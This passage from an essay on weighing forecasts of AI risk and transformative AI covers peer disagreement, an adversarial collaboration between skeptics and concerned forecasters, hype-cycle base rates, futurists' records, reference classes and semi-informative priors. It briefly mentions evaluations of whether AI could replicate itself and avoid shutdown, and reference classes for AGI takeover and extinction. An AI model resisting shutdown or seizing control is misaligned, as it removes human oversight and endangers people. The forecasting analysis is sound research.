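Adam Elga argues that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. If you expected beforehand that the two of you would be right equally often when you disagreed, disagreeing gives you no reason to favor yourself. David Christensen illustrates a similar view with a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, and that neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from their own.

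Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the original evidence. If one friend added correctly and the other did not, the first has better support for her answer, and it seems wrong to require both to adjust their views by the same amount. Kelly may be right about what each friend should believe, but his view gives little help to a third diner who hears only the two totals, and an outsider to the AI debate is in that diner's position.

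People who accept equal weight still need to decide how to apply it. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some event at 0.12% and a peer puts it at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives 1.7%. Both methods give the two forecasters equal weight, but the first result is about six times the second.

It is also unclear whether opponents in this debate are peers. Elga himself noted that people who disagree about a subject like abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions. If they set those questions aside, they have little left to judge each other's reliability by. Forecasters of AI disagree about how fast the world can change and how far to trust a long theoretical argument, so each side can find reasons to think the other is the worse judge. A good record on short-range forecasts is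 one of the few qualifications that both sides can recognize without settling the dispute.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational Bayesians who begin with the same probabilities cannot disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The theorem does not rule out disagreement among real forecasters, who do not begin with the same probabilities and may doubt that their opponents are rational.

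### Twenty-two people who tried to find out why they disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought opponents together to see whether discussion would change their minds. In a 2022 tournament, it asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity and gave them incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much in four months. This is less puzzling if the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions whose answers would not embarrass anyone soon, than if they were good Bayesians. It also fits with the strongest believers in AI risk making extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

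Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the main arguments for AI risk, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the source of their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's essays on the most important century. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and recommended many of the concerned participants.

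The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence was unrelated to the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

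Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement.

The two sides may have disagreed because they did not understand each other. The researchers asked all participants for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other side's case mostly matched what the other side had written. This is moderate evidence against that explanation, though someone can summarize an argument well without understanding why others find it convincing.

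Different expectations about what would happen by 2030 explained little of the disagreement between concerned participants and skeptics. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds, and participants made forecasts on the most promising 33. The question that brought opponents closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from METR not finding these abilities, which would slightly reassure the concerned participant. If METR did find them, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly would.

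**They expected different things in the long run.** The researchers found substantial evidence for this. The median skeptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned participants gave 40%, so much of the dispute was about when such outcomes might come.

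The skeptics and the concerned participants disagreed about more than AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared.

The participants disagreed about catastrophe far more than about the arrival of powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Somebody who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely may still expect AI that can do most intellectual work. But the skeptics' date of 2450 suggests that many of them did not expect such AI to take over the course of history soon.

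The study also makes a missing consensus weaker evidence against a claim. If informed people can argue for eight weeks without converging, even a true claim may go without agreement for a long time. In the earlier example of a mature field, suppose the chance that the field has not endorsed a true claim is 0.6 instead of 0.3. The listener's credence then falls to 6.6% instead of 3.4%. The inference is limited because the researchers chose these 22 people for their disagreement and gave them a question whose answer nobody can check for decades. A field working on questions that can be checked sooner might converge faster.

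### Reasons to distrust the arguments

The most serious reason for distrust is that people may have searched much harder for arguments on one side. Sempere observes in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments about AGI, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments against them. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a question. If supporters work full time and find eight, while opponents spend an afternoon and find two, a fair-minded reader will see eight arguments for and two against, even though the two sides are evenly matched.

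A member of Sempere's forecasting group compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection and sincerely feel that they are winning. This weakens one of Goldman's tests for novices, because the side that answers every objection may just have had more people preparing answers. People who find the case for AI risk absurd rarely spend years refuting it, so the best version of their case never gets written. The forecaster admitted that having ready answers doesn't prove the believers wrong, since defenders of evolution also had ready answers to everything creationists said.

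Selection could also explain a finding that seems to favor the believers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew less about AI safety concepts gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. The paper suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who think the subject is silly have little reason to learn its concepts, so the skepticism may come first. The adversarial collaboration gives some support to this second reading, because its skeptics studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and barely changed their minds.

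Insularity adds to the problem. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* reports that when Open Philanthropy first made AI safety a priority, it relied on informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about AI. Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspects that the community rewards them for it. He says that separating people from their usual surroundings makes them more receptive to both true and false beliefs. But people who move there also meet the engineers who build the systems and may learn something from them.

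Money and careers can distort judgment without anyone lying. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company that needs investors has a reason to believe that its product will transform the world. A safety researcher whose salary depends on donors' fears has a reason to believe those fears are justified, and a commentator who has built an audience by mocking AI has a reason to keep dismissing it.

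It is harder to say which way these interests push. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some executives of warning about AI because regulation would protect them from competitors. An editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* criticizes, said that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies by weakening the case for regulation. Both accusations are about motives for warning of danger, but they assume that the warnings have opposite effects on regulation. *Big bang, low bar* also objects that the editorial dismissed leading scientists such as Stuart Russell without comparable expertise on the other side.

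Sempere's own estimates are a guide to how much these doubts should matter. He was arguing against estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. After taking everything into account, he put the chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070 at about 40%, and the chance of doom at about 10%, which is far below near-certainty but also well above 1%.

### Does publicity find the flaws?

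Karnofsky shared the worry that the best critics had not yet spoken. He answered with Cunningham's Law, an internet saying that the quickest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had tried discussing the hypothesis that this could be the most important century with AI researchers and economists, but their case was too vague for anyone to refute. So they wrote technical reports and paid outside experts to review them. In his view the hypothesis survived, and he came to believe it more strongly. If the real experts were ignoring it because it sounded silly, making it better known and more respectable would attract their criticism. He thought this was the best next step even for someone who only wanted to prove him wrong.

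The more likely critics are to expose a false claim, the stronger the evidence a claim gains by surviving their criticism. Suppose a true claim always survives, and critics have a 50% chance of exposing a false one. A true claim is then twice as likely to survive as a false one, so survival raises a credence from 10% to 18%. If critics would expose a false claim only 10% of the time, the credence rises to just 11%.

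In 2022 at least one group took up the invitation, when a red team (people who set out to find faults) published a critique of Karnofsky's article. They agreed with his reading of the technical reports and considered his forecasts reasonable, but complained that his definition of transformative AI was imprecise and that he never said how much weight he gave each source. They also pointed out the uncertainty in one of those sources, the biological anchors report, whose author thought that a probability of transformative AI by 2036 anywhere from about 2% to 45% might be defensible.

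The critics combined the three reports that gave dates in several ways. The resulting probabilities of transformative AI ranged from 8% to 19% by 2036, in line with Karnofsky's "more than 10%", and from 27% to 41% by 2060, somewhat below his 50%. In response, Karnofsky added a footnote explaining which reports nobody had reviewed. The critics usefully checked whether his forecast followed from the reports, but they did not analyze the expert reviews or try to overturn the reports themselves. They came from a program connected with effective altruism, a movement Open Philanthropy is also close to, so they were not the distant experts Karnofsky hoped to provoke.

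Publicity can also entrench a mistake. As a claim becomes respectable, more people repeat it on trust, and more of them have jobs that depend on it. Newcomers then take the number of believers as evidence, although many believers are only repeating one another. With AI, belief may also change the outcome. Fisher and Severini argue that believing AGI is coming creates pressure to build it first. A forecast that draws in money and talent could bring AGI sooner, and critics who were right about the original evidence would then look wrong.

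Publicity can correct an error or spread it, depending largely on what happens to the critics it attracts. Sempere's colleague suspected that people who leave the AI debate would have weak arguments if asked for their reasons as they left, but might have much better ones after years of work, which almost nobody pays them to do.

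## Base rates for hyped technologies

Someone who cannot judge the arguments about AI can still look up what became of earlier technologies that caused this much excitement. The skeptic's reasoning goes:

1. People expect enormous things of AI.
2. Most technologies of which people expected enormous things disappointed them.
3. AI does not differ from those technologies in any way that matters here.
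4. AI will therefore probably disappoint people too.

The second premise is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The word "hype" can make this premise look stronger than it is. If hype means expectations that exceed what a technology later delivers, every hyped technology disappoints by definition, and nobody can know that AI is hyped until it has disappointed. The premise is informative only if the reference class includes every technology that caused great excitement, even those that met expectations.

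People also mean different things by disappointment. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, found no shared meaning of "AI hype" among the think tank's staff and the experts it asked. Some meant startups whose valuations had grown faster than their profits. Others meant companies that put an AI label on products that hardly use it, or claims about what AI will be able to do and when. A crash in AI shares would support the complaint about valuations but would be weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

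### What the hype cycle measures

The best-known data come from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. It published its first "hype cycle" in 1995, according to Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), a retrospective by the investor Michael Mullany. In the model, a breakthrough or product launch draws attention, and expectations rise to a peak that the technology cannot yet justify. Expectations then fall into the "Trough of Disillusionment" as early users report poor performance and low returns. They recover slowly as companies learn what the technology is good for and adopt it widely.

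Gartner's Hype Cycle charts mostly track confidence. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* reports that Gartner uses stock market activity, media mentions and its clients' questions to help place a technology on the curve. None of these measures how well the technology works, so confidence can fall while the technology improves. 404 Media's *Generative AI hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment* reported Gartner's June 2024 judgment that generative AI had passed its peak of expectations. Gartner (2026) found in October that investment in AI was still strong but that companies were getting uneven value from it. The following month, however, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic had sped up.

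It isn't clear that technologies follow the curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. They suggested keeping the idea that expectations can peak, collapse and recover, but studying it within older models of how technologies mature. Their result is equally awkward for optimists who see today's disappointment with AI as a stage before success and for skeptics who see today's excitement as a stage before collapse.

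The figure most useful to skeptics comes from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and the magazine's own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and wide adoption, and that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

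The one-fifth figure is a share of all the technologies, while the four-in-ten figure is a share of those that entered the trough, so neither is the failure rate for exciting technologies. If every technology that recovers from the trough is then widely adopted, the fifth that complete the cycle are the same technologies as the four in ten that recover. About half of all the technologies must then have entered the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4), and about 30% of the total never came out (0.5 × 0.6). The other half never entered it. Some of those may have faded quietly, but The Economist found that many technologies, such as cloud computing, solar power and social media, become widely used without a boom and bust. The data support the claim that a technology usually does not recover once it has badly disappointed people, which is narrower than the skeptic's second premise.

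Even six in ten may be too high. Gartner's Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years, and that software for managing customer relationships took about 20 years to become standard in business. A 2024 tally would count a technology that entered the trough in 2018 as a failure, even though most of that time was still to run. The Economist allowed for this when it listed home 3D printers, carbon nanotubes and Web3, a plan to rebuild the internet around blockchains, as technologies that have not come back, "or at least not yet".

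Hype is also a poor guide to which technologies will matter. *Worth Reading* (2020) summarizes Mullany's conclusions, including that nobody noticed some major technologies even while they were becoming mainstream. Success on the hype cycle also requires far less than transformative AI would. Cloud computing counts as a success because many companies use it, but it changed the world less than farming or steam power did. These charts therefore can't give skeptics a base rate for changes of that size.

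### Late technologies and failed companies

Britain's 19th-century railways are a standard example of a mania that ended badly for investors. The Economist recounts that people from Charles Darwin to John Stuart Mill put money into railway shares before the market crashed. The companies then used the capital they had raised to lay track across the country, and the railways transformed the economy. The dot-com crash that began in 2000 brought down 135 large internet companies, including pets.com, but telecommunications firms had by then spent billions on the fiber-optic cables that today's internet runs on. Someone who correctly predicted in 1999 that pets.com would go bankrupt would still have been badly wrong to conclude that the internet would not matter.

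AI could therefore become transformative even if AI companies crash. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in The Economist, expected an expensive build-out, then a collapse when people realize they don't know how to use AI productively, and then a slow recovery as they learn. But a crash could delay the technology by cutting off money for research and computers, which would matter much more to a forecast for 2036 than to one for 2100.

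Some hyped technologies succeed, but much later than expected. Gartner's first chart, in 1995, showed speech recognition as nearly mature, but it took decades more to mature. A call center that bought it in 1996 would have wasted its money, but it would have been wrong to conclude that computers would never understand speech. Karnofsky's timeline spreads its probability over many decades, so a 20-year delay would still leave the arrival of transformative AI within his forecast. The same delay would falsify a prediction that AI will surpass almost all humans by 2027.

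### How scored forecasters did

A more direct way to test predictions is to collect old ones and count how many came true. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists later graded them. Karnofsky asked the firm Arb Research to do something similar for the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers, so the sample wasn't selected for accuracy. Arb excluded their fiction and searched 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction.

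Karnofsky published the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, whose title states his conclusion. The engineer and blogger Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor track records.

| Forecaster | Graded by | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, all 100 innovations | Albright's panel | under 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener, computers and communication | Albright's panel | about 80% |
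| Asimov | Arb Research | about 50% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | about 50% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | about 35% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Luu | 3% |

A forecaster's measured accuracy depends a lot on who grades the predictions. Supporters of Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers, often claim that 86% of his predictions came true. That figure covers 147 predictions, of which 115 supposedly came true and another 12 were off by a year or two. Luu graded a list of predictions cited in an article that made this claim and found that 7% were correct. Much of the gap must come from how generously people read loosely worded predictions.

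The difficulty of the predictions matters just as much. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, because Caplan makes conservative predictions and mostly bets against other people's rash ones. Some of Heinlein's successes were similarly safe, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions detailed and far from obvious, which makes Asimov's 50% hit rate more impressive. Suppose a writer in 1964 named 20 developments that well-informed people would each have given a 5% chance. On average, one would come true, so a writer who got ten right would have shown remarkable foresight despite a hit rate of only 50%.

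Karnofsky argued that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than Asimov's, because the people making them consult experts, weigh objections and state probabilities, while novelists like Asimov were mostly guessing. He added that even a hit rate like Asimov's or Heinlein's would be enough to take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century. But a forecaster's hit rate across many kinds of predictions is not the probability that the boldest one is right. Someone who is right half the time about telephones and kitchens may still be wrong nearly every time about the end of work. Professional effort does not guarantee accuracy either. Kahn and Wiener were among the most respected futurists of their day, yet most of the innovations they rated as "very likely" did not arrive on time.

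Luu thought the method mattered more than the effort. The worst forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and knew little about most of them. Kurzweil, for example, expected progress to accelerate in almost every field. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual increase in the United States was about 0.2 years per year, and a simple graph would have shown that it was not accelerating. Luu's more accurate forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who was 50% accurate, knew their fields deeply and learned from their mistakes. The evidence about the good forecasters is weaker because, as Luu admits, they were chosen from memory, and people remember the ones who were right.

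Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. Forecasts from experts had the most events that eventually happened, which suggests that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. This work grew out of a project for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the project's 2012 report, in which Carie Mullins warned against forecasts that lack dates, measurable quantities and events that anyone can check.

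Contrary to a common belief about hype, forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early, so the general record gives no reason to add 20 years to every date. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, a difference they could not explain, and Albright's panel gave computing its best grades too. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, but it is much easier to predict that computers will become cheap and common than to predict when they will replace scientists, and any forecast for 2060 is less reliable because it looks so far ahead.

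None of these studies can settle how far to trust a forecast that gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser searched for studies of past forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations. Most past forecasters gave no probabilities, so we can't check their calibration. Muehlhauser considered grading some old forecasts himself but decided the results would probably not justify the effort.

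### AI's own failed predictions

Some early forecasts about AI were also too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which is close to the modern definition of HLMI. That had not happened by 1985, and it still has not.

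Hype about AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, according to a review by Luke Muehlhauser that his colleague Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI*. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term, partly because earlier failures had made them cautious. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow problem. Companies hoped to sell them, but few people claimed they would soon match a human mind. This history is more complicated than the common view that human-level AI has always been "just around the corner".

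Muehlhauser also found that people often exaggerate the hype in the best-known early predictions. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, may be an example. The organizers wrote that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of the field's problems in one summer. This was optimistic, but they promised much less than in the popular story, which holds that they expected to build a thinking machine in that time.

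The Economist, by contrast, describes decades of hype and despair, with great excitement in the 1960s over programs such as the chatbot ELIZA and "AI winters" in the 1970s and 1990s, when interest and money dried up. Both accounts can be right, because The Economist describes changes in enthusiasm and Muehlhauser examines what people expected. AI has disappointed investors and research funders several times, but researchers as a group seem to have predicted human-level AI within a few decades only once before the present wave.

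One failure is a small sample, but a troubling one because the people who made the mistake were the leading experts of their day. It also affects how much today's predictions are worth as evidence. After 1973, most AI researchers stopped saying that human-level machines were a few decades away. If they had always believed it, their saying so now would have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it would be no evidence either way. Their optimism may respond partly to real progress, though money and fashion surely play a part as well.

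Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected several decades of predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and resembled both non-experts' predictions and predictions that had already failed. This gives skeptics a good reason not to trust any single expert's date. It is a weaker reason to think that human-level AI is far off, because people guessing without much evidence can guess too late as well as too early.

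In Muehlhauser's view, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantive early case against the optimists. Muehlhauser guessed, but could not be sure, that he would have found it persuasive at the time. Dreyfus argued that the programs of his day followed explicit rules, and that much of human skill does not work that way. He did not rely on failed predictions, since there were hardly any in 1965. A skeptic today could likewise explain what current systems lack.

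### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates. This reference class problem is especially hard for AI. A venture capitalist might class AI with other exciting products, most of which have modest effects. An economic historian might compare it with general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which spread through most of the economy. That comparison unfairly favors people who expect AI to be transformative, because historians put a technology on the list only after it has spread. Another class is past promises of human-level AI, none of which came true. Some people who fear AI compare it with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often been a disaster for other animals.

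The choice of reference class often depends more on a theory of history than on facts about AI. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off but thinks another always takes over and climbs more steeply, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Skeptics have plenty of precedents if AI is one more technology that will level off. But if it is part of a single acceleration that began long before computers, Kurzweil has only one case to study, and it is unfinished.

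Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find out how much the choice matters. He collected reference classes for what superhuman AGI would do to the world if someone built it. His numbers are therefore not forecasts of when it will arrive. These are four of his estimates:

| Reference class | What it estimates | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | chance that one transforms society | 1.25% to 17.8% | 13.7% |
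| Arrivals of a more capable species | share of other species that die out | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Known threats such as asteroids | chance of human extinction | 0% to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The estimated chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,600-fold difference, depending on how the author combined the reference classes. The estimated share of humanity's current resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. The author calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and asks readers not to treat the numbers as final.

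The estimates also depend on choices within each class. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple count would give a probability of zero. To avoid this, Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical correction that in effect adds half a success and half a failure to the record:

estimate = (number of successes + 0.5) ÷ (number of cases + 1)

If a historian lists nine inventions that once seemed to threaten humanity, and none of them caused extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%. If the historian lists 99, it is 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.5%. The estimate falls because the historian used a broader definition of a threatening invention, even though the danger of AI is the same in both cases.

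The row about major inventions comes closest to the question of transformative AI. Most inventions that looked as if they might transform society did not, but even the lowest estimate is above 1%, so this record does not justify dismissing the possibility. A skeptic could multiply the mean estimate of 13.7% by a 50% chance that AGI arrives by some date, and conclude that there is about a 7% chance that AGI arrives by then and transforms society. A believer would answer that earlier inventions could not invent things, and would look for a different reference class.

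Critics call this exchange "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with a new class. Freitas-Groff takes the objection seriously but doesn't think it defeats the method. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the range of results shows which answers are hard to support. The exercise also shows people which comparison their view depends on. For example, the more weight they put on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

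### How the starting point changes the answer

After choosing a base rate, people still have to adjust it for what they know about AI in particular. Suppose three people agree that all this evidence is ten times as likely if transformative AI is coming by some date as if it is not, and differ only in the reference class they chose.

| Base rate | Odds before the evidence | Odds after the evidence | Credence after the evidence |
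|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | about 34% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 10 to 4 | about 71% |

The lowest and highest of these base rates are close to the ends of Freitas-Groff's range for major inventions. The three people already agree about AI models, so discussing those further would not resolve their disagreement. They would do better to discuss which inventions belong on the list.

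A forecaster can easily count the same fact twice in this calculation. Someone might class AI with electricity rather than 3D printers because it can already do many kinds of work. That fact has then helped set the base rate, and if it also goes into the likelihood ratio, the final credence will be too high. Skeptics can make the same mistake in the other direction if they class AI with failed promises because of the errors of the 1960s, then lower their credence again because AI researchers have been wrong before. The long period without success should also count only once, either in the choice of class or in a separate calculation such as the semi-informative priors.

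### The outside view and its critics

Forecasters often call an estimate based on past cases the "outside view" and one based on the details of the case at hand the "inside view". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the difference while working with a team on a school curriculum. The members each estimated that they needed about two more years, but they ended up needing eight. After hearing the estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he made his own two-year estimate, but he had not thought to use it.

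Kahneman and Dan Lovallo concluded in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. Philip Tetlock, who studies superforecasters, and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff cites both findings to defend his method, and adds that a useful base rate may feel wrong because people find this way of thinking unnatural.

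A superforecaster could use these findings to make a strong case for caution about AI. Every technology that excites people comes with reasons why it is special, and those reasons always seem convincing to the people who know it best. The superforecaster would therefore ask whether enthusiasts could have given the same reasons for carbon nanotubes. They could have cited large investments, brilliant researchers and rapid early progress, so these should change the estimate only a little. Long chains of reasoning deserve particular suspicion, because a single mistake can ruin them and the person who made it usually can't see it. On this view, a forecaster should start with the record of major inventions and adjust the estimate slowly from there.

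Some evidence does pass the test. AI is helping with research on the next generation of AI, and nobody could have made a similar claim about carbon nanotubes. Also, most of the evidence for the outside view comes from groups of similar cases with known outcomes, such as school curriculums. The success of Tetlock's forecasters on short-range questions is a reason to start with base rates for AI too, but it doesn't show which base rate to use.

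Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. They might say that AI belongs with failed predictions of utopia, then treat any reply about AI itself as a failure to take the outside view. Freitas-Groff agrees that this is a misuse and thinks the conversation should start with a reference class.

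Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made a broader objection in a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*. He argued that people now use "outside view" for many different methods, including counting similar cases, extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting whatever sounds strange. Tetlock's research supports counting similar cases much better than it supports distrusting strange claims, but the shared name makes all the methods seem supported by it. Kokotajlo suggested that people drop the term and name the method they are using.

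The AI debate supports his point, because methods called "the outside view" give conflicting answers. Deferring to AI researchers gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. Extending METR's graph of the tasks that AI can complete suggests continued rapid progress, while the record of past promises of human-level AI suggests another failure. Defenders of the term can fairly reply that most of these methods still draw on statistics instead of a theory, and that people who enjoy theories need reminding to do that.

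A well-chosen reference class can be useful even when it is small and odd. Some people have argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the processing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI might arrive when computers match that of the human brain. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the machines of the 1980s to insects and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within 50 years. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that computers had reached roughly insect-level intelligence in the 1970s, though he may not have meant it very seriously. People have evidently found it easy to see insect-level intelligence in whatever machines they had, which is a reason to distrust the next person who does, unless they have tested a particular program against a particular insect on the same task.

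## How strong the evidence must be

Forecasters who start from the record of past inventions still have to decide how much evidence should move them away from it. Many skeptics answer with a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous: extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' theorem turns the maxim into arithmetic. An extraordinary claim is one with a low starting probability, or prior, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio:

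likelihood ratio needed = odds to be reached ÷ starting odds

| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.3 | 12 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.1 million | 10 million |

Evidence with a very high likelihood ratio can look ordinary. Suppose a newspaper prints 4,271,903 as the winning number in a lottery with ten million tickets. That number had a 1 in 10 million chance of winning, yet readers are right to believe the paper. If another number had won, the paper would almost certainly not have misprinted it as 4,271,903, so the ratio is enormous. Weak evidence can also combine into strong evidence. Five independent pieces with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 243.

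Believers in transformative AI can therefore accept the maxim. They disagree with skeptics about how low the starting probability is. Karnofsky suggested that people who find a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder who expects her startup to be the next Google may have a good answer to every question, but hardly any startups become Google. Once she knows this is the objection, she can explain what makes her company different. Skeptics of transformative AI can point out that people have tried to build it for a long time, that only one century can be the most important, or that the economy has grown steadily.

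### Seventy years of trying

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year, this person hears how much work has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain date.

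The simplest version of his method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the forecaster gives it a probability p, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. A forecaster who chooses 1/300 reasons like someone who has already seen 300 trials, one of which succeeded. Every year without AGI adds another failure to that record, so after n failures the chance of success in the next year is:

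1 ÷ (n + 1/p)

The chance that the next year fails is therefore (n + 1/p − 1) ÷ (n + 1/p). To find the chance that m years in a row all fail, the forecaster multiplies m fractions of this kind, with n rising by one each time. The bottom of each fraction cancels the top of the next, which leaves (n + 1/p − 1) ÷ (n + m + 1/p − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives:

chance of success within m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1/p − 1)

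AI research had gone on for 70 years by 2026. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the following 15 years is 15 ÷ 384, or about 4%.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used p = 1/2 to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. With that value, the chance of AGI within 15 years is 15 ÷ 86, or about 17%. But Laplace's choice makes little sense for a difficult research project. In 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each trial lasted a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would rise to 99%, even though nothing about AI would be different.

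In 1956, the forecaster would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 1/p − 1 years.

| First-trial probability (p) | Years to an even chance, as judged in 1956 | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/72 | 17% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 1/120 | 11% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1/170 | 8% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 1/370 | 4% |
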